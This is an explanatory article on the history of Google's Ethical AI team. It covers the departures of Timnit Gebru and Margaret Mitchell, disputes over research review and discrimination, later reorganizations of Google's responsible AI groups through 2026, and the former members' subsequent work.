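In January 2023, Google laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programs, as part of cuts that affected about 12,000 people at Google and its parent company. That was a small loss for an organization that began with about 100 engineers, and it does not by itself show that Google singled the team out.

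Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was "continuing to invest" in the teams applying its AI principles. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that its chatbot was safer than its competitors'. The investigation is weak evidence of how most of the ethics staff felt, because eighteen people who agreed to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample. It is stronger evidence about the rules for product reviews, because Lemoine had described the same voluntary system a year earlier and Gabriel did not dispute it in the reply Bloomberg quoted.

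The most detailed episode in Bloomberg's investigation involves the responsible innovation group and Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. Bloomberg did not report that the Ethical AI team was involved.

In December 2022, Gennai told her staff that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scores products on how ready they are for the public, and she suggested that a score of 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough to launch. Child safety still required 100 percent. In March 2023, according to people familiar with the matter, members of her group reported in an evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them. Google released Bard shortly afterward and called it an "experiment".

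Gennai answered that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Her account and that of Bloomberg's sources differ on how much she was to blame, but in both, Google's reviewers could not block a launch they warned against.

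### Reorganizations from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. The Ethical AI team had begun inside Brain, but responsible AI stayed in Google Research, which now reported to James Manyika. Dean became chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind.

The closest thing to a successor that Google has described is a team called Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC), which Wilcox (2023) introduced in *Responsible AI at Google Research*. TASC was part of Croak's center at that time. Like the Ethical AI team, it combined computer scientists with social scientists. It studied bias against people with disabilities and queer people, and how AI could work for communities outside the West. It also extended the earlier work on Model Cards with a guide to documenting datasets. Its staff included Díaz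 and Prabhakaran.

According to the CV of Wilcox, who led TASC until September 2023, the group had more than 17 people and separated from another Google unit, People + AI Research, in late 2022. So TASC was not simply Mitchell and Gebru's old team renamed, though it clearly continued some of that team's work and some of the team's members may have joined it. No published account traces TASC back to that team.

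Google announced a bigger move in April 2024, when Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research were going to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the company's central Trust and Safety department. He said the changes would make it clearer who was accountable for what.

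It is harder to establish that every team moved. The Tech Policy Press contributor biography *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran* lists him as a co-lead of TASC at Google Research, and the biography *Dr. Jamila Smith-Loud* lists a related group, the Impact Lab, there too. Neither biography is dated, so both may predate the move, or these groups may have stayed in Google Research.

Croak's position in 2026 is also unclear. TIME's *Marian Croak*, published in August 2026, calls her vice president for Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology at Google. NCWIT's *Marian Rogers Croak*, which mentions awards she received in 2026, calls her vice president of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML. Basic machine learning research is one of the three areas Pichai assigned to Google Research in 2024, so the second title would fit if Croak had stayed there while some of her teams moved, but neither profile confirms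 this. She told TIME that she wants the industry to judge AI models by qualities such as cultural intelligence and lasting value, as well as by technical tests.

At least two other executives share responsibility for the subject. Laurie Richardson, who heads Trust and Safety, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, wrote the foreword to the company's 2026 report on responsible AI, according to AI Magazine (2026). In it, Google (2026) says its approach is "fully embedded" in research and product development.

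Pichai and Hassabis announced in the summer of 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Dean would leave Google after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation for scientific research, with Google as a founding investor. The announcement does not connect his departure to the events of 2020.

In August 2026, Google was preparing to move a 90-person team that assesses the risks of its Gemini models out of DeepMind. The team would join the public policy and government relations division in September, according to Darth Sahara's Russian-language report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported worries that the team would lose access and independence. The team's work includes chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which the Ethical AI team did not study, and neither report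 connects the two groups.

The last members known to have called their workplace the Ethical AI team were Hanna and Dylan Baker, in February 2022. Google Research's undated team page, *Responsible AI*, describes Croak's whole organization and does not mention an Ethical AI team. It still features a paper by Hanna, and another on auditing algorithms by Mitchell, Gebru and others. No announcement that Google closed the team has come to light. Most likely, the company gradually absorbed the team's remaining members into larger groups, but nobody has publicly documented when that happened or where each of them went.

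### DAIR and the former leaders' later work

Gebru launched DAIR on December 2, 2021, exactly a year after Google ended her employment. That June, she had said she wanted to model an independent institute on the Ethical AI team and her experience with Black in AI. DAIR set out to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI research and document how AI affects marginalized groups, with a focus on Africa and African immigrants in the United States. One of its first projects used satellite images of South African townships to study the legacy of apartheid. In 2024, it published a report with two German institutions on the exploitation of content moderators and people who label data for AI.

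DAIR has employed at least three of Gebru's former Google colleagues: Hanna, Dylan Baker and Moorosi. As an outside institute, it does not need a technology company's permission to publish, but it lacks the direct access to Google's engineers that the Ethical AI team had.

In 2021 Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models and datasets, and later became its chief ethics scientist. Developers who publish models on its site commonly describe them with model cards.

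On September 30, 2026, Gebru was named one of four winners of that year's Right Livelihood Award, an international prize for work toward a more just and peaceful world. In its *2026 Announcement* (2026), the Right Livelihood foundation honored her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". It had considered 200 nominations from 72 countries, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) lists the ceremony for December 1 in Stockholm.

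## What insiders, Google and journalists say went wrong

Google blames the loss of the team's two leaders, Gebru and Mitchell, on their own actions. Former team members blame censorship, discrimination or both. Some researchers also think the way Google set up the team left it with little protection in a serious dispute. Several people, including Gebru, hold more than one of these explanations.

### Conduct and procedure

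Google says publicly that "Stochastic Parrots" broke the review rules and overlooked relevant research, that Gebru's message to the women's mailing list was unacceptable from a manager, and that Mitchell copied confidential files. Some of Gebru's colleagues also found her too ready to confront people, a broader complaint that Dean's email to staff does not mention.

One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behavior was "very far outside the norm" and described a dispute from the summer of 2020. A man had posted an enthusiastic message about a new text-generation system on a mailing list for AI papers. Gebru replied with a warning from a prominent woman in the field that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. Others kept discussing the original message without mentioning hers. She told them that ignoring her was part of a common and toxic pattern, and a heated argument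 about racism and sexism at work followed. The researcher thought such episodes led people to avoid Gebru or certain technical subjects. Gebru agrees that the argument became heated but says it was productive because it made colleagues pay attention to what she and other women experienced at Google.

The evidence for this complaint comes from one anonymous employee and some anonymous Reddit posts, though Gebru confirms its outline and admits that she made enemies by being outspoken. The complaint helps explain why managers were so guarded with her in November 2020.

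That doesn't explain why Google refused to negotiate. Other Google researchers told Simonite that papers about AI often cause unease inside the company, but that authors can usually work through their managers' objections. Nicholas Carlini and his coauthors exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers over their paper on how language models leak training text, and it came out in mid-December 2020, two weeks after Gebru's exit. Gebru's paper was also about language models, but she got a list of faults that her manager was only allowed to read aloud to her.

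Harsh criticism sent to many colleagues did not automatically cost a Google researcher his job. In February 2021, Carlini told hundreds of colleagues that when a Google lawyer makes researchers' worries sound nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Like Gebru, he had attacked the company's handling of a paper in an internal message that then reached the press. According to his *Career Update* (2025), he stayed until March 2025 and left by choice. Unlike Carlini, though, Gebru had offered to resign and had told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, and Kacholia judged her by the standards of a manager. Google may also have been more careful after the uproar in December.

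Simonite found that even some people who thought Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered Google's response ham-handed.

### Suppression of commercially awkward research

Gebru and Mitchell accused Google of censoring research that could hurt its business. Their best evidence is the sensitive topics review, described in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. Google's standard review already checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Under the new procedure, which three employees said began in June 2020, Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. These included face analysis, self-driving vehicles, religion, location data, systems that recommend web content, and software that sorts people by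 race, gender or political affiliation. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

One of the three papers that Google asked authors to soften was about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people next on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation, produce unfair results and contribute to political polarization. The published paper says instead that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

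In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the authors toned down a passage about mistakes made by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source. In the third paper, Carlini and his co-authors cut a discussion of how a model that repeats its training text might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Google declined to comment on the Reuters report.

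The recommendation paper is the most convincing of these cases because Reuters saw the draft, and the change went well beyond tone, replacing a warning about the technology's possible harms with a statement of its possible benefits. All three papers concerned technology that Google used in its own products. Google allowed all three to be published, but Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw hers or remove the Google employees' names. Reuters could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through a sensitive topics review.

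Months of meetings delayed the team's study of Waymo's public pedestrian data. Gebru wanted the study to cover people who use wheelchairs or canes as well as skin tone. In those meetings, Bloomberg reported, Waymo employees asked why the team cared about skin color and what it planned to do with the results. Waymo said it used a range of sensors and methods to reduce bias. After Gebru's exit interrupted the project, the company said the work had resumed, but Waymo would review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them.

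Waymo had a reasonable interest in accurate conclusions about its cars' safety. But an outside academic using the same public data would not normally need the company's permission to publish. Gebru's team had the same parent company as Waymo, which made it easier for Waymo to control the result.

Google can point to considerable evidence in its defense. Dean knew about the Stochastic Parrots paper and had encouraged Gebru to work with people developing language models. He also said that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. At the staff meeting in February 2021, he said that he wanted ethical AI research, including studies of the technology's environmental effects. According to BusinessLIVE, he objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. Gebru defended the citation by saying that many of Google's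 peer institutions had cited the same source. That doesn't settle whether the number was right, but authors can correct a wrong number.

Dean's encouragement makes it unlikely that he set out to keep Gebru away from the subject, but the product leaders whom Kacholia mentioned to her may have objected only when they saw the draft. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads", which the employee called the oldest and most powerful parts of the company. Google was already using its language model BERT in its search engine. The 200 papers show that Google did not suppress critical research in general, but the count could include softened papers, so it doesn't measure how freely the researchers wrote.

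In Tech Brew's *How Google’s 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023), Mitchell explained more fully why the authors had wanted to publish when they did. She said they had pushed hard because they knew language models were about to take off, and she described her role as "basic due diligence on a technology that Google was heavily invested in". This is slightly at odds with her earlier expectation that readers would find the paper boring, but a survey with no new findings can still come at an inconvenient time for a company about to spend heavily on the technology.

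The conflict over publication continued long after both women had left. Carlini wrote in 2025 that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined in 2018, and that he had been able to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He blamed the leaders of Google DeepMind and praised his immediate managers. The following month, the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release papers that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini model look worse than others, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*.

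These reports concern a different lab in a much more competitive market, so they can't explain why Google acted as it did in 2020. But they suggest that the trouble over publication wasn't limited to Gebru. Carlini worked on security, and he didn't mention discrimination when he publicly explained why he left.

### Discrimination and mishandled complaints

Gebru also said that Google had reviewed her work differently because of her identity. She and Mitchell had been complaining about the treatment of women in Google Research since late 2018, well before the company objected to the paper on language models.

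That autumn, thousands of Google employees walked out after the New York Times reported that the company had given $90 million to a departing executive accused of sexual misconduct. Gebru, two months into her job, joined them. She wrote to the Brain Women and Allies mailing list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior positions, and Dean and a human resources representative called her to a short meeting.

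Gebru and Mitchell then took a longer list of concerns to Dean over lunch. Mitchell said vague complaints about her personality had cost her a promotion. Gebru said a man with less experience had joined Google Brain at a higher level than hers. According to people familiar with the conversation, Dean promised to look into the claims but disputed that Google systematically gave women lower positions or that Mitchell's treatment was related to her gender. Google later promoted Gebru. Dean told her the hiring committee had not seen her whole résumé, an explanation she doubted. He also let Mitchell change supervisors.

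The most serious complaint concerned a male researcher in Dean's organization. In the fall of 2018, Gebru and a colleague told their bosses that people at another institution where he worked had accused him of sexual harassment, four people told Bloomberg. About a month later, Dean announced a major research initiative and put the man in charge, according to several people. Dean fired him in July 2019 for what people familiar with the matter called "leadership issues". The man's lawyers then accused Gebru and her colleague of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised the two women to hire their own. They did, and heard little more about the matter after their lawyers told Google it had a duty to represent its employees.

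Google said it began investigating immediately after receiving reports about the man's conduct at the other institution. It said he left a month after it received allegations about his behavior at Google, before that inquiry was complete. A spokesman called many of the accounts given to Bloomberg inaccurate, without specifying which, and said the company took firm action against employees who broke its rules. Google's reply does not explain why Dean would promote him at that point, although an employer should not punish someone over an unproven accusation. If the company began investigating when it says it did, he got the new role during the inquiry or shortly after it.

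Gebru and Mitchell also said that colleagues left them out of meetings and email threads and denied them credit for their work. In 2019, they and two others circulated a document saying that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags" and that senior managers dismissed complaints about inequality as "temper tantrums". Mitchell said a human resources representative had called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional. Google said it found no evidence that anyone in the department had used those words.

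Dean has defenders, including Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist who has known him for 30 years and told Bloomberg that he was "a good human being -- across the board and on these issues". Dean and his wife had given $4 million to Howard University, a historically Black institution, and he had donated to Black in AI. He also supported Gebru's career for two years, which suggests that he was not simply hostile to her. He approved additional positions for the Ethical AI team so that it could hire a more diverse group of scientists, and he helped Gebru get a promotion in 2020. Google gave her a diversity award in 2019.

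Dean's diversity rating fell 27 points from the previous year, when about 89 percent of the people who answered had approved. The fall probably reflects anger at how he handled Gebru's exit more than a long-standing grievance. But the earlier score doesn't show that all was well before. Alex Hanna recalled in her resignation letter that an executive had told staff there were too few Black women in Google Research to report their level of dissatisfaction without risking their anonymity. An average over thousands of employees can hide the experience of a group that small.

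Hanna and Dylan Baker published their letters together. In hers, Hanna argues that the problem extends beyond Dean. She draws on sociologists who study "racialized organizations", meaning organizations whose ordinary rules and habits maintain racial inequality even when they look neutral. In her view, tech companies do this through how they recruit, promote and make money. Her examples include performance reviews that overlook the care work women did during the pandemic, and hiring committees that turn down candidates of color for vague reasons.

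Hanna combines this with the work of Sara Ahmed, who argues that people learn how an institution works by complaining about it. A complaint usually names a person, and the employer then asks whether that person behaved badly. Hanna thinks the employer should look further. People who complain discover unwritten rules, and they learn that managers apply some written rules strictly to marginalized employees and loosely to white men and to Asian men of high class or caste. On this view, praise for Dean's character is irrelevant because decent managers can run an unfair system, and replacing Kacholia or hiring a kinder executive would not fix it.

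Hanna's main example is the two-week rule for reviewing papers, which Google invoked against Gebru but, according to several researchers, did not enforce evenly. To show that race or gender made the difference, we would need to know whose late papers Google let through, and the published figures do not break them down by author. Hanna also applies her argument to Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. She may be right about all of them, but a condition common to the whole industry cannot explain why Google's team in particular lost its leaders that winter, after two years of growth.

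### How Google set up the team

The team depended heavily on a few people. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Samy Bengio, her manager, was "the only reason I feel like this didn't happen to me before", and that protecting her and Mitchell probably got him into trouble with other leaders. The two women in turn protected their staff. Some researchers told Bloomberg that the team had tried to exist "on an island within Google" and failed. Once Kacholia bypassed Bengio, the team had no formal protection to rely on.

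The Ethical AI team also had competition from several other Google groups working on AI safeguards, in the research and global affairs divisions. Simonite describes these groups as more closely tied to the company's business. In September 2020, Google held a meeting on language models, its most important new technology, without Gebru's team. Two of the other groups attended, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics. Some people suspected that these groups thought Stochastic Parrots intruded on their territory, but that is speculation, since Simonite quotes nobody from the groups who objected to the paper.

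Google's remedy was a larger organization with more money and a single head. Dylan Baker told Tech Brew in 2022 that none of this was "changing the power dynamics at all", because Google could still fire everyone the next day. Baker's resignation letter described the company's responsiveness to its staff as a perk that Google no longer needed to offer. Baker suggested that employees may have had real influence over the company in its early days, when they were a small group of similar people with plenty of capital. But that influence had never extended to the temporary and contract workers who, Baker wrote, made up more than half of the workforce.

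Mitchell had accepted much of this when she joined. She told Bloomberg that she expected discrimination at Google but believed she had to be "in it with people" to influence where AI was going. The team's work on Gmail and face recognition partly supports her view. Working at a large company also had practical advantages, since AI ethics jobs elsewhere were scarcer and paid much less, and few universities had comparable data and computing power.

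Carlini made a similar case in 2025 when he left Google for Anthropic, another AI company, after considering a university post and founding a nonprofit. He thought he could do the most good at a company that trains large models, where he could influence their design before release. He argued that the important things are what the people in a company want and what its procedures make easy or hard. But he also advised readers never to trust a company completely, and admitted that Anthropic had given him assurances that others might not get. Such personal assurances have the same weakness as Bengio's protection of the Ethical AI team, since they last only as long as the people behind them have the power to honor them.

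Others wanted protection that did not depend on personal goodwill. In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their papers and how, and that corporate labs set up channels for whistleblowers. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation whom Gebru had mentored, concluded that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". Gebru has come to agree; in an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said research funding should come from sources other than companies or the military.

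The team's weak position explains why it could not survive a conflict with management, but not what started the conflict. Google had run the team in much the same way since 2018, and for two years it grew and won some arguments. Where to put such a team was still unsettled in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google's plan to move its AI risk team out of DeepMind worried some employees because it would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying.

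### Books since 2025

Two recent books by people close to the dispute are mainly about the conduct of the AI industry as a whole, rather than Google's treatment of its researchers. Karen Hao, who interviewed Gebru for MIT Technology Review in December 2020, centers *Empire of AI* on OpenAI, a choice Newfield (2025) approves of in *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*. *The AI Con* is by Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Hanna, a former member of the team. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they argue that AI is often less capable than its promoters claim and that companies use it to undermine workers.

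The publisher's description of Simonite (2026), a short French book of Simonite's account, contains errors. It dates Gebru's dismissal to 2021 instead of December 2020, and says she had demonstrated the limits of large language models, although the paper surveyed other people's results. It also presents her story as proof that critical research is impossible inside a big technology company. Simonite's own reporting is less absolute, since it includes several times when the team changed what Google did.

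Gebru has not yet published her own full account. Her publisher plans to release her book *Deep Unlearning*, which it describes as part memoir and part manifesto, on February 16, 2027.
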